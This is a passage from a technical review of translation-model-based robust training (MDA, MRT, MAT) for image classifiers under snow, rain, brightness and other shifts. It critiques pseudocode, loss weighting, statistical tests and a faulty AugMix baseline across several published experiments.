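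The effect grows with the batch. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss on one image when its setting varies at random, and assume that it is the same for all images and that the losses are independent and roughly normal. Independence is reasonable here, since the pseudocode draws a separate setting for every image. The largest of ten values from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so choosing per image raises the mean loss by 1.54σ. When the choice is between whole batches, the ten candidates are batch averages, and the average of 64 independent losses has a standard deviation of only σ/√64 = σ/8. The expected rise is

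$$\frac{1.54\,\sigma}{\sqrt{64}}\approx 0.19\,\sigma$$

This is one eighth of the rise from choosing separately for each image. In most rounds, some images draw heavy snow and others light snow, so the differences average out. Under the same assumptions, an image gets the hardest of its own ten settings about 14% of the time, compared with 10% if the choice were random.

Even with 50 rounds, the expected rise for a batch of 64 is only 0.28σ. Assuming normal losses also understates the pseudocode's disadvantage, because a classifier's losses are often skewed, with many near zero and a few very large. If they followed an exponential distribution, choosing per image over 10 rounds would give a rise of 1.93σ, while choosing per batch would still give about 0.2σ.

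If the experiments followed the pseudocode, MRT with ten draws was nearly the same as MDA with one draw but used ten times as many translations. Similar accuracy for MRT and MDA would then be weak evidence about the value of hard examples, because MRT would have selected hardly any. It would also have been less likely to select translations in which the sign had become illegible. This is an inference from the printed algorithm, and the program that produced the published results may well choose per image, as the prose describes. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues define k as the number of samples "per example", which fits a separate choice for each image but does not settle how they compared the losses.

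The fix requires no extra loss calculations, because the training program already computes 64 separate losses before adding them and can compare each one with the highest loss so far for the same image.

MAT also sums the losses over the batch, but it still searches separately for each image. The setting δⱼ affects only the translation of image j, so the derivative of the total loss with respect to δⱼ is the derivative of that image's own loss. Classifiers with batch normalization are a slight exception, because each image has a small influence on the others.

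### Clear and translated images carry different weights

With the default settings, MDA adds three losses on translated images to each loss on a clear image, while MRT and MAT add only one. Translated images therefore make up 75% of MDA's training loss and 50% of the loss for the other two methods. Since λ cannot exceed 1, no permitted value makes the shares equal when k = 3. Equal shares would require dividing the three translated losses by three.

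This makes it harder to compare MDA with MRT in the original experiments. If MDA performs better, the cause could be its random choice of settings, the larger number of different images it trains on, or the greater weight on snowy images. That extra weight could also hurt its performance on clear test images. Separating these causes would require running MDA with its translated losses averaged, or with a single draw.

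The number of losses can also change the size of the training steps. For the small-image datasets, Robey and colleagues used the Adadelta optimizer, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling the whole loss has little effect on step size. On ImageNet they used stochastic gradient descent, whose steps grow in proportion to the loss. If the program adds the losses as the pseudocode does, using three translated images instead of one would act somewhat like raising the learning rate.

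Martínez-Martínez and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They paired each clear image with one changed image and added the two losses with equal weight, whether the change came from the translator, PGD or AugMix. They trained only ERM without changed images. Their comparison of MDA with MRT and MAT therefore isolates the choice of δ much better than a comparison using the original default settings.

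### Where MAT starts and how far it goes

MAT starts every search at δ = 0. This is an odd starting point in an eight-dimensional space, because fewer than 0.2% of MUNIT's Gaussian codes have a length below 1. MAT therefore generates its first image from a region where the decoder was rarely trained, and the first gradient depends on how well the decoder works there.

A fixed start also limits variety. If a sign is hard to read at one end of the box, where the light is dim, and at the other end, where the snow is thick, a search from the centre moves in whichever direction the loss rises faster at that point. This may happen epoch after epoch, so the classifier would train on few images from the other end until its weights had changed enough to reverse the slope. Researchers who train against pixel changes commonly randomize the starting point for a related reason. A classifier can learn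 to make its loss almost flat at the exact points where the search begins, while the loss stays steep a short distance away.

MAT, as printed, multiplies the step size by the gradient itself, so a small gradient means a small step. In pixel-based training with p = ∞, PGD normally uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves by the full step size in every round. With a step of 0.01 and a bound of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, four rounds are enough to move a pixel value from the centre of the allowed range to its edge.

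For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. If p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and z_y is the score from which it computes that probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y)$$

The derivatives for the wrong labels add up to 1 − p_y as well. All else being equal, δ moves only one fiftieth as far in a step for an image that the classifier gets right with 99% confidence as for one it gets right with 50% confidence. The search would then mostly change images that are already difficult and leave the easy ones near δ = 0. For an easy image, ten steps might produce almost the same picture as no steps at all, even if another δ in the box would have produced a blizzard that fooled the classifier.

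The severity of this problem depends on the step size α. Robey and colleagues give a value of 0.01 for PGD training but list none for MAT. If MAT also used 0.01, the loss would have to be very sensitive to δ for ten steps to cross much of a box that extends one unit from its centre. A very large α would instead push δ to the sides of the box, where the projection would hold it. The best value probably differs between translators, since the same change of 0.1 in δ may add a few snowflakes with one decoder and a storm with another. Dividing each image's gradient by its length, or using only its sign, would let δ move as far for easy images as for hard ones.

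Two hybrid methods, which Martínez-Martínez and colleagues call MDAT and MRAT, change where MAT's T gradient steps start. MDAT starts from one random setting, drawn as in MDA. MRAT first runs MRT with k draws and starts from the setting with the highest loss. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues credit earlier work with trying such combinations on changes in brightness and contrast.

The random start in MDAT adds little computation, because the T gradient steps still account for nearly all of it. It avoids the fixed starting point, but the gradient at an easy image can still be too small to move the search far. MRAT's computation grows with k + T, so at the usual values of ten each it makes twenty translations per image before the weight update. If its first stage chooses per image, MRAT should begin each climb from a setting harder than about nine tenths of those in the box. If the first stage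 chose whole batches, as the printed MRT does, the ten extra translations would give a starting point little better than MDAT's random one.

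## Accuracy gains on the learned condition, and what worst-case search adds

The easiest test for a translation model uses the condition it learned. If G learned snow from one collection of signs, the classifier is tested on other snowy signs from that collection. Robey and colleagues ran this test on seven shifts and compared their three training methods with ERM, PGD training and ADDA.

### Seven shifts in 2020

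For each shift, they trained a translation model on images from A and B and tested every classifier on held-out images from B. No classifier had labels from B. The classifiers had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and were trained for 100 epochs. MDA, MRT and MAT used their default settings, and PGD training used twenty steps within the usual bound. The table shows accuracy on B in per cent, with the average over the seven shifts in the last row.

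| Shift from A to B | ERM | PGD | ADDA | MDA | MRT | MAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, low to high brightness | 30.5 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, low to high brightness | 40.3 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 14.7 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
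| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | 16.1 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 62.3 | 16.5 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| Average | 49.0 | 48.1 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 64.2 |

MDA and MRT beat ERM on every shift, by 8 to 40 points. On snow, MDA raised accuracy from 52.0% to 74.5%, removing almost half of the errors. MAT did slightly worse than ERM on SVHN contrast and eight points worse than ADDA on SVHN brightness, so Robey and colleagues' claim that their algorithms significantly outperform the baselines in every scenario holds for MDA and MRT but not for MAT.

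The SVHN and GTSRB shifts are more extreme than their names suggest, because Robey and colleagues left out the middle of the range of brightness or contrast (the difference between the largest and smallest pixel value). For GTSRB brightness, A holds images with a mean pixel value below 40 and B holds images with a mean above 170. Training on the whole dataset would include labelled examples of both kinds, so ERM's 30.5% on bright house numbers is not typical of SVHN classifiers. The gains show how well G can compensate when one kind has no labels at all.

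ADDA is a weaker baseline here than it should be. It scored below 28% on four of the seven shifts, including 16.1% in snow, where ERM scored 52.0%. The adaptation step, which Robey and colleagues ran for a fixed 100 epochs using a public implementation, probably destroyed much of what the network had learned from A. An engineer with no labels from B would struggle to notice such a collapse, let alone fix it by tuning. But these results are evidence about one run of ADDA more than about domain adaptation in general.

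The table also has no classifier trained on labelled images from B, so it doesn't show whether 74.5% in snow is close to the best this small network can do.

### Why random draws might be enough

MDA's average accuracy is within a point of MRT's, and MAT's is lower than both. This is less surprising than it may seem, because the test measures average accuracy over images from B, while the min-max objective targets the worst setting.

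Suppose that G has learned its condition perfectly, so that translated images, together with the labels of their originals, have the same distribution as real images from B. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim B}\big[\ell(x',y;w)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P_\Delta}\big[\ell(G(x,\delta),y;w)\big]$$

The left side is the classifier's expected loss on the test condition. If MDA draws δ from P_Δ, it minimizes the right side plus an extra term for clear images. With a perfect translator, random draws therefore train the classifier directly on the expected test loss. MRT and MAT minimize the maximum loss over δ, which is at least as large as the average. This may lower accuracy in ordinary snow while raising it in rare blizzards.

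Search could still help for several reasons. The test images may be harder than a typical output of G, which is likely if training draws settings from a box that leaves out the heaviest snow. Hard images might also speed up learning, since an image that the classifier already labels with high confidence hardly changes its weights. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for someone who cares mostly about blizzards. A better measure would count a test sign as correct only if the classifier reads it correctly under every one of many snow settings. The experiments below all measure average accuracy, so they can't show whether search achieves low worst-case loss, which is the goal of the min-max objective.

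### One draw against the hardest of ten

MRT with a single draw is random augmentation. Comparing it with MRT at ten draws isolates the effect of choosing the worst draw, because both versions give clear and translated images the same weight. Robey reports this comparison in his thesis for twelve shifts, over five trials. The table shows the nine shifts that used a learned translator on SVHN or GTSRB.

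| Shift | ERM | One random draw | MRT, ten draws | MAT, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 35.2 | 60.2 | 58.1 | 40.7 |
| SVHN, bright to dark | 33.3 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 19.3 |
| SVHN, medium to all brightnesses | 61.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| SVHN, change of hue | 67.8 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 51.6 |
| SVHN, erasing | 57.0 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 42.0 |
| SVHN, colour to grey | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 51.8 |
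| SVHN, grey to colour | 69.8 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 57.5 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 67.0 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 65.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 74.8 |

Across the twelve shifts, using ten draws instead of one raised accuracy on four, lowered it on six and left it unchanged on two. The largest gain was 0.6 points, the largest drop was 2.1, and the average change was a drop of half a point. Robey concludes that diverse examples are often more useful than examples chosen for their high loss.

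The evidence for this is weaker if MRT chose settings for whole batches in the experiments, as it does in the printed algorithm, because it would then have selected few hard images.

Robey and colleagues also varied k, the number of draws or gradient steps, on the SVHN brightness shift:

| k | MDA | MRT | MAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
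| 20 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 76.3 |

MDA and MRT are the same method at k = 1, so the half-point difference in their accuracy (81.7% and 81.2%) is presumably chance and gives a rough idea of the noise. MRT's rise from 81.2% to 82.6% at ten draws is larger, but not by much, and the thesis experiments show no such rise on average.

MDA loses two points between k = 1 and k = 50, even though more random draws should give a better estimate of the average loss and perhaps a small gain. The classifier may be fitting the translator's flaws, because MDA adds up its losses without dividing by k. At k = 50, the clear photographs, the only real images in training, supply one loss term in 51.

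MAT's accuracy drops by six points as the number of search steps, k, rises from one to ten. MAT starts every search at δ = 0, so unless the step size was large, a single step leaves all images close to that setting, and the classifier trains on roughly one bright version of each house number. It still scored 81.9%, as well as classifiers that trained on random settings. For brightness, most of the gain may therefore come from moving the images into domain B, with little added by variety within B. Snow could easily behave differently, since two heavy snowfalls can hide different parts of a sign.

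### Different accuracies for the same shift

The two tables from 2020 give different accuracies for SVHN brightness, although both describe the shift as low to high brightness. MRT with ten draws scores 70.9% in the table comparing methods and 82.6% in the table testing k. MAT with ten steps scores 52.2% in the first and 75.7% in the second. MDA scores 69.5% in the first with its default of three draws, but 81.7% and 81.1% in the second with one and five draws.

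Robey's thesis offers a possible explanation for the gap between the 2020 tables. It describes several SVHN brightness experiments that divide the images differently. Random augmentation with one draw scores 68.2% when A is bright and B is dark, and 73.9% when A has medium brightness and B is the whole dataset. It scores 77.5% in a variant of the second experiment that tests only on dark images. The choice of images can thus shift accuracy by almost ten points, so a change of brightness thresholds could account for the gap. But none of these set-ups matches either table, so the thesis doesn't settle the question.

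The gap of almost 12 points for MRT is much larger than any difference between MRT and MDA within a table. Methods can therefore be compared safely only within a single experiment, and a gain quoted for "SVHN brightness" means little without the details of the split.

### Gradient search gives erratic results

MAT's results vary far more than those of the other two methods. In the 2020 comparison, it beat MRT by 14 points on GTSRB brightness and lost to it by 13 on GTSRB contrast. In the thesis experiments, which used the ten largest classes of GTSRB, MAT instead lost to MRT on brightness and beat it on contrast. On SVHN, MAT fell below ERM in six of the seven thesis experiments shown above. On dark test images, it scored 19.3%, compared with 33.3% for ERM.

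In that last result, MAT scored 14 points below ERM. MAT also trains on the clear originals, so useless translations should have left it near ERM. The classifier must have learned something harmful from the translations, or training must have gone wrong in some other way.

The two publications differ on whether MAT's weakness comes from images that are too hard or too easy. Robey and colleagues suggest that accuracy may fall as k grows because extra gradient steps find more challenging images. In the thesis, Robey argues that MAT may miss challenging images because it searches only locally, whereas random draws cover the whole nuisance space. Recording the classifier's loss on the images each method selects, and looking at a sample of them, could tell the two explanations apart. If many of the digits were illegible, that would be a third explanation.

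### SVHN brightness against hand-written transformations

Later experiments show that MAT does not always fail on SVHN brightness. For *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) trained small classifiers on dark house numbers and tested them at three brightness levels. They used a pre-trained translation model from Robey and colleagues and ran each method with five random seeds.

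The comparison also includes two methods that use hand-written transformations, DataAug, which randomly changes the brightness of each training image, and AugMix. A third method, AugMix-RT, applies MRT's idea to AugMix by generating several altered images and training on the one with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy and calibration error in per cent, with the reported spread over the five runs for the bright images.

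| Method | Dark images | Medium images | Bright images | Calibration error, bright images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4 | 67.4 | 44.3 ± 4.3 | 47.8 ± 6.8 |
| PGD | 89.4 | 75.6 | 50.7 ± 7.5 | 36.2 ± 12.8 |
| DataAug | 87.3 | 86.6 | 77.7 ± 2.5 | 19.0 ± 1.5 |
| AugMix | 88.9 | 86.9 | 82.6 ± 1.8 | 7.8 ± 1.8 |
| AugMix-RT | 88.9 | 86.5 | 82.7 ± 0.7 | 5.8 ± 1.4 |
| MDA | 83.9 | 84.8 | 78.4 ± 2.1 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
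| MRT | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.9 |
| MAT | 87.7 | 85.9 | 80.3 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.7 |
| MDAT | 86.7 | 84.3 | 78.2 ± 1.2 | 8.1 ± 1.3 |
| MRAT | 87.8 | 83.9 | 76.9 ± 0.8 | 8.9 ± 1.4 |

The translation model raised accuracy on bright images by more than 30 points over ERM, close to the gain from 2020. But a random brightness change, which takes a line or two of code, raised it almost as much, and AugMix did better than any method that used the translator.

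The comparison favours the hand-written methods, DataAug and AugMix. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained both with the brightness function of PyTorch, a software library, and used the same function to make the medium and bright test images. The translator had learned instead from photographs that were bright to begin with. MAT still came within about two points of AugMix, which is a respectable result under these conditions. But an engineer who can write the change as a formula has little reason to train a translation model for it.

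The evidence that worst-case search improves accuracy is again modest. MAT beat MDA by 1.9 points on bright images. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, two equally good methods would differ by this much by chance about one time in nine. AugMix-RT beat AugMix by 0.1 points. The hybrids, which start MAT's search from a random setting or from MRT's choice, did slightly worse than MAT alone.

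Worst-case search may improve calibration more than accuracy. MAT's calibration error was 5.5%, compared with 7.7% for MDA, and by the same calculation a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in sixty. AugMix-RT also had a lower calibration error than AugMix, but that difference is less certain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran further experiments on contrast, smaller training sets and moving from handwritten digits to SVHN. The model-based methods again beat ERM and PGD training, but none of them was clearly best.

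### Snow and rain with five seeds

For snow and rain, no simple formula competes with the translator. In work presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the same small network on clear signs from CURE-TSR and tested it at every severity from 0 to 5, with 3,334 images per severity and condition. They ran each method with five seeds. Their classifier training was independent of the 2020 experiments, but they kept the earlier translator design.

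Their second measure, besides accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n test images into M groups by the classifier's confidence in its answer and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{M}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of images in group b, acc(b) is the share of them that the classifier labels correctly, and conf(b) is its average confidence on them. A classifier that is 90% confident on average and right 60% of the time has an ECE of at least 30%. A car using such a classifier could act on wrong labels without any warning that they might be wrong.

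The table gives accuracy at severity 5, the heaviest snow and rain. The number after each model-based method is the severity used in training. A dash means the text gives no figure.

| Method | Snow | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | below 70 | 57.9 |
| PGD | below 70 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| MDA, severity 5 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| MRT, severity 5 | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| MAT, severity 5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |
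| MRAT, severity 5 | – | 60.1 |
| MDA, severity 2 | – | 66.1 |
| MAT, severity 2 | – | 70.2 |

In snow, the three ways of choosing δ perform almost equally well. All three beat the baselines in accuracy and cut the ECE from over 30% to about 20%, though a classifier with an ECE of 20% is still badly overconfident.

The advantage shrinks in light snow. At severity 2, PGD training reached 96.6% accuracy and the best hybrid 97.2%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend MDA for mild conditions because it takes little compute and is nearly as good as MAT, but snow this light leaves few errors for any method to remove.

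Rain is a harder condition, and the method's results are weaker there. After training at severity 5, MDA and MRT beat ERM by only 1.3 and 1.6 points, which Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe as clear gains. MAT's gain of 4.9 points is more convincing. Calibration improved more than accuracy, with an ECE of 20–22% for the model-based methods and over 30% for ERM. The researchers also say MAT has the best calibration in heavy rain, at 20.6%, but they report a slightly better 20.0% for MRAT.

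AugMix scored 28 points below ERM in rain, with an ECE of 54.6%. Its hand-written operations don't resemble rain, so there was little reason to expect them to help, but the size of the drop is surprising. The reduced version of AugMix used here might be the cause. Beating AugMix is weak evidence that learned rain is better than hand-written rain, because none of the baselines added streaks or drops to the signs.

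### Training on light rain worked better in heavy rain

Classifiers trained at severity 2 gave the best results in heavy rain. MAT scored 70.2% when trained at severity 2 and 62.8% when trained at severity 5, and MDA scored 66.1% and 59.2%. The pattern was the opposite for MRT and MDAT in snow, where training at severity 5 raised their accuracy at severity 5 by two to three points.

How surprising this is depends on what the training severity controls. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues define it as a bound on the nuisance space. If the severity 5 bound contains the severity 2 bound, the classifier did worse when training could use more kinds of rain. But the levels also match those of CURE-TSR, so severity 2 may mean that the translator learned from images of light rain. The 70.2% would then also be a result on heavier rain than the translator had seen. The translator might learn to render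 rain more faithfully from light-rain images because the sign is still visible in them.

An engineer has to choose a severity before knowing which one works, because comparing the two directly requires labelled photographs of heavy rain, and the approach is meant for people who don't have them. Without them, the expected gain over ERM in heavy rain ranges from 1.3 to 8.2 points for MDA and from 4.9 to 12.3 points for MAT.

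### How strong is the case for MAT?

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared MDA and MAT with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated uncertainty:

$$t=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The m's are the two methods' average results, the s's are the standard deviations across runs, and both n's are 5. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. For each condition, the comparison is between the best version of MDA and the best version of MAT at severity 5.

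| Comparison | Difference, MDA minus MAT | 95% confidence interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow, accuracy | 0.3 | −1.3 to 1.9 | 0.650 |
| Snow, ECE | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 | 0.591 |
| Rain, accuracy | −4.1 | −7.2 to −1.0 | 0.016 |
| Rain, ECE | 1.6 | −2.2 to 5.4 | 0.343 |

Only the difference in rain accuracy is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.016). It narrowly misses the threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125 set by the Bonferroni correction, which accounts for the greater chance of a false positive across four tests. Choosing the best training severity by its test results also makes the p-value somewhat too low. But MAT beat MDA by a similar margin, 3.6 points, when both trained at severity 5. Gradient search seems more likely than not to have helped in rain.

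Some of the nonsignificant differences are estimated more precisely than others. In snow, the interval for accuracy rules out an advantage for MAT of more than about 1.3 points, so the two methods are close. In rain, the interval for ECE is so wide that MAT could be better by five points or worse by two. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues summarize the tests as showing that MDA matches MAT at severity 5 without a statistically significant drop in performance, but their own results show a significant drop in rain accuracy.

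They also ranked all the methods on accuracy and ECE across both conditions and all severities, and averaged the reciprocals of the ranks. MAT trained at severity 5 came first with 0.506, and four of the top five methods used gradient search. MDA was not among them. However, this score ignores margins, so winning by a tenth of a point counts as much as winning by ten points. The methods were close in snow, so some of MAT's lead could come from differences too small to matter.

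MAT, which uses gradient search, took the longest to train, so its accuracy gains have to justify the extra time. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did not time the hybrids, which in most comparisons did no better than MAT. Of the three original methods, MRT is the hardest to justify on these results, because it makes ten translations per image and never beat MDA by more than 0.3 points at severity 5. It would be sensible to start with MDA and try MAT if a test on labelled bad-weather data shows room for improvement.

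### Smaller gains than in 2020

The gain in snow shrank between the two sets of experiments, mostly because ERM did better. MDA scored nearly the same in both, with 74.5% in 2020 and 76.1% in the later study. ERM scored 52.0% in 2020, whereas Martínez-Martínez and colleagues put it below 70% at severity 5, and one of their graph captions gives about 55–65% for the three baselines together. MDA's gain was therefore 22.5 points in 2020 and probably closer to ten in the later study.

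In rain, the model-based classifiers themselves did worse. The 2020 gains over ERM were 11.1 points for MDA and 12.7 for MAT. Gains in the later study were close to these only with training at severity 2, where MDA gained 8.2 points and MAT 12.3.

Differences between the two protocols could explain this. Robey and colleagues label the snow and rain shifts only as "no→yes", without a severity. ERM's 52.0% in snow suggests a severe level, since even PGD training scored 96.6% at severity 2 in the later study. Robey and colleagues also used three translations per image for MDA instead of one, and reported a single figure for each method with no spread. The later figures are averages over five runs at a stated severity, so they are the better guide to what another team should expect.

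### Small classifiers and simulated weather

All the classifiers in these comparisons are small networks trained from scratch on tiny images. Robey tried four convolutional networks on one SVHN brightness shift and found that MRT and MDA beat the baselines with each of them, but the four are too alike to show what happens at a larger scale. A large classifier pretrained on millions of varied photographs may already have learned a good deal about snow, so its accuracy after ordinary training could be higher, leaving the translator less to add. It might also make better use of the translated images, so the gain from translation could be larger or smaller. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues list the simple network, the single dataset and the single type of translator among the limitations of their study.

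Every snow, haze and rain result above comes from CURE-TSR's simulated weather, so none of them measures how the method performs on a real winter road. At each severity level, the effects program produces all the snow in much the same way. Real snow looks different depending on the wind, the camera and the time of day, and wet flakes stick to the sign.

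## Gains beyond what the translation model has seen

A team that trains a translation model for snow one winter may later face heavier snow, unfamiliar signs, or snow together with fog. In the comparisons above, G was mostly trained on images from the same collection and condition as the test images. Robey and colleagues also ran four experiments in which the training images for G differed from the test images in collection or condition.

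| Experiment | Images that G learned from | Test images | What stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | CURE-TSR signs at levels 0 and 2 | CURE-TSR signs at levels 3 to 5 | Kind of condition, kind of sign |
| Classes | ImageNet classes 0–9, clear and corrupted | Corrupted images of classes 10–59 | Kind of corruption |
| Dataset | One collection, such as handwritten digits | Another, such as Japanese characters | Kind of change |
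| Two conditions | Each condition separately | Both conditions at once | Both kinds of change |

In all four experiments, the translation model G had already learned the kind of change that the test images showed, so none of them tests whether, for example, training on snow helps in rain.

### Heavier weather

For each of four conditions in CURE-TSR, Robey and colleagues trained the translation model G on unlabelled signs at levels 0 and 2. They then used MRT with ten draws to train a classifier on labelled clear signs. ERM and PGD training had the advantage of labelled images from both levels. The table shows accuracy in per cent at levels 3, 4 and 5.

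| Condition | MRT | PGD with level-2 labels | ERM with level-2 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 88.0 / 77.8 / 70.7 | 82.9 / 77.3 / 61.8 | 86.5 / 74.8 / 60.9 |
| Haze | 83.9 / 79.1 / 70.1 | 83.8 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 55.2 / 54.0 / 47.5 |
| Loss of colour | 90.5 / 89.6 / 89.4 | 84.7 / 75.2 / 64.9 | 87.9 / 85.1 / 78.8 |
| Rain | 80.7 / 78.7 / 74.8 | 68.9 / 66.4 / 60.5 | 72.7 / 71.7 / 66.9 |

MRT scored highest in all twelve comparisons. Its average lead over the better baseline grew from 3 points at level 3 to 7 at level 4 and 11 at level 5.

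Between levels 3 and 5, MRT dropped 17 points in snow but only one when the signs lost their colour. Removing more colour does little harm to a classifier that has learned to recognise signs by their shape. Heavier snow hides more of the shape, and training on light snow can't restore what is hidden.

Surprisingly, MRT beat classifiers trained on labelled level-2 images. If G had copied level 2 perfectly, its translated signs would have looked like the real ones the baselines trained on, and the accuracies should have been similar. One possible reason is that G generates new snow for a sign in every epoch, while the baselines reuse a fixed set of images. Wong and Kolter saw a smaller advantage of this sort when training on random outputs of their generator beat training on the real corrupted images by about three points.

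Alternatively, G may overshoot, producing heavier snow at some settings than any level-2 picture contains. That would help at level 5, but partly by luck, since another translation model might undershoot. Training with ERM on one fixed translation of each sign would help distinguish the two explanations.

The ERM baseline for haze looks suspiciously low. ERM trained with labelled light haze scored 55.2% at level 3, while PGD training with the same labels scored 83.8%. In the earlier comparison, ERM trained without any haze labels scored 57.2% on hazy signs of unstated severity. MRT's 22.6-point lead over ERM at haze level 5 is therefore less trustworthy than its 16.7-point lead over PGD training.

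Training G on light weather may have lowered MRT's scores very little. When G learned from the test condition itself, MRT scored 74.0% in snow, 72.5% in haze and 75.2% in rain. The level-5 scores here are lower by 3.3, 2.4 and 0.4 points. The comparison holds only if the earlier test images were about as severe, and ERM's score of 52.0% in snow suggests they were. A small loss would also fit the good results in heavy rain that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues got from training at severity 2.

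The table gives no spread for any of its figures, and no classifier combined the translator with labelled level-2 images. The results therefore don't show whether a translator would help an engineer who already has labels for light snow.

### New classes of object

In the experiment on classes, Robey and colleagues trained one translator for each of five ImageNet-C corruptions, using only ImageNet classes 0 to 9. They then used MDA with three draws to train a ResNet-50 classifier on clear images of classes 10 to 59. Most domain adaptation methods, including ADDA, cannot do this. The table shows how often the classifier's first answer was correct and, in brackets, how often its top five included the correct label.

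| Corruption | ERM | AugMix | MDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 20.9 (49.9) | 1.10 (8.3) | 31.1 (61.2) |
| Contrast | 41.1 (73.4) | 0.72 (6.76) | 50.0 (79.5) |
| Brightness | 26.9 (59.2) | 0.56 (5.20) | 53.0 (81.7) |
| Fog | 8.7 (29.5) | 29.1 (57.8) | 24.6 (50.8) |
| Frost | 16.3 (39.0) | 29.5 (58.4) | 36.0 (67.2) |

MDA beat ERM on every corruption, by 9 to 26 points. The translators must have learned something about the corruptions that does not depend on the ten classes they were trained on.

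However, the new classes are fairly similar to the old ones. In ImageNet's usual numbering, classes 0 to 9 are seven kinds of fish, the cock, the hen and the ostrich, while classes 10 to 59 are other birds, amphibians and reptiles, so no translation model had to add snow to manufactured objects such as lorries or teapots.

MDA also updated the classifier's weights twice as many times as ERM, because it used batches of 32 images instead of 64 for the same 100 epochs. Some of its gain could come from the extra updates, and running ERM with batches of 32 would show how much.

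The table doesn't include results on clear images, so it is hard to tell how much the corruptions lowered accuracy. Robey and colleagues compare ERM's scores with the 80% or more they would expect from a ResNet-50 on clear ImageNet. But that figure comes from a paper on billion-scale training, and they trained their own classifiers on clear images of only 50 classes.

### A faulty AugMix baseline

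AugMix's scores on snow, contrast and brightness are implausibly low. With 50 equally common classes, random guessing would average 2% top-1 accuracy and 10% top-5 accuracy, and AugMix scored below both on all three corruptions.

Chance can't explain the 0.56% score. If the test used 50 pictures per class, as ImageNet's standard test set does, 0.56% is 14 correct answers out of 2,500. Random guessing would get about 50 right (2%), with a standard deviation of 7, so a score this low suggests a systematic error, such as a mismatch between the label numbers in training and testing.

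AugMix also uses no corrupted images in training, so all five tests can use a single AugMix classifier. A classifier that recognizes 29.1% of foggy pictures seems unlikely to recognize only 0.56% of brightened ones. Either the five scores come from different training runs, some of which failed, or something went wrong in three of the tests. Robey and colleagues ran the public AugMix code with its default parameters and describe the low scores as a drop in AugMix's accuracy, without suggesting a fault.

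AugMix's inventors got very different results. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, trained ResNet-50 on all thousand ImageNet classes and measured the corruption error. For a corruption c, this is the classifier's error rate summed over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

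Compared with standard training, AugMix lowered this error from 86% to 75% on snow, from 79% to 58% on contrast and from 65% to 58% on brightness. It lowered the error on all 15 corruptions, and the average fell from 80.6% to 68.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness, so the training did not include them. The average hardly changed when they varied AugMix's settings, so the default settings are unlikely to have caused the collapse.

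Any comparison should therefore leave out the three scores. On fog and frost, where AugMix's scores are plausible, AugMix averages 29.3% and MDA averages 30.3%. AugMix used no images of either corruption, whereas MDA needed a separate translator for each. The experiment shows that translators can help with new classes, but it gives little reason to prefer them to AugMix.

In the rain experiment of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, AugMix scored 28 points below ERM. They had left out AugMix's consistency loss, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because AugMix kept most of its benefit without the loss when its inventors, Hendrycks and colleagues, tested it on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The error rate was 26.9% with standard training, 13.1% with AugMix but no consistency loss, and 11.2% with the full method.

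AugMix may be poorly suited to rain on small traffic signs, since the same group got good results with it on house numbers in 2024. Rerunning both the ImageNet and the rain experiments would be more useful than guessing further about the cause.

### New datasets

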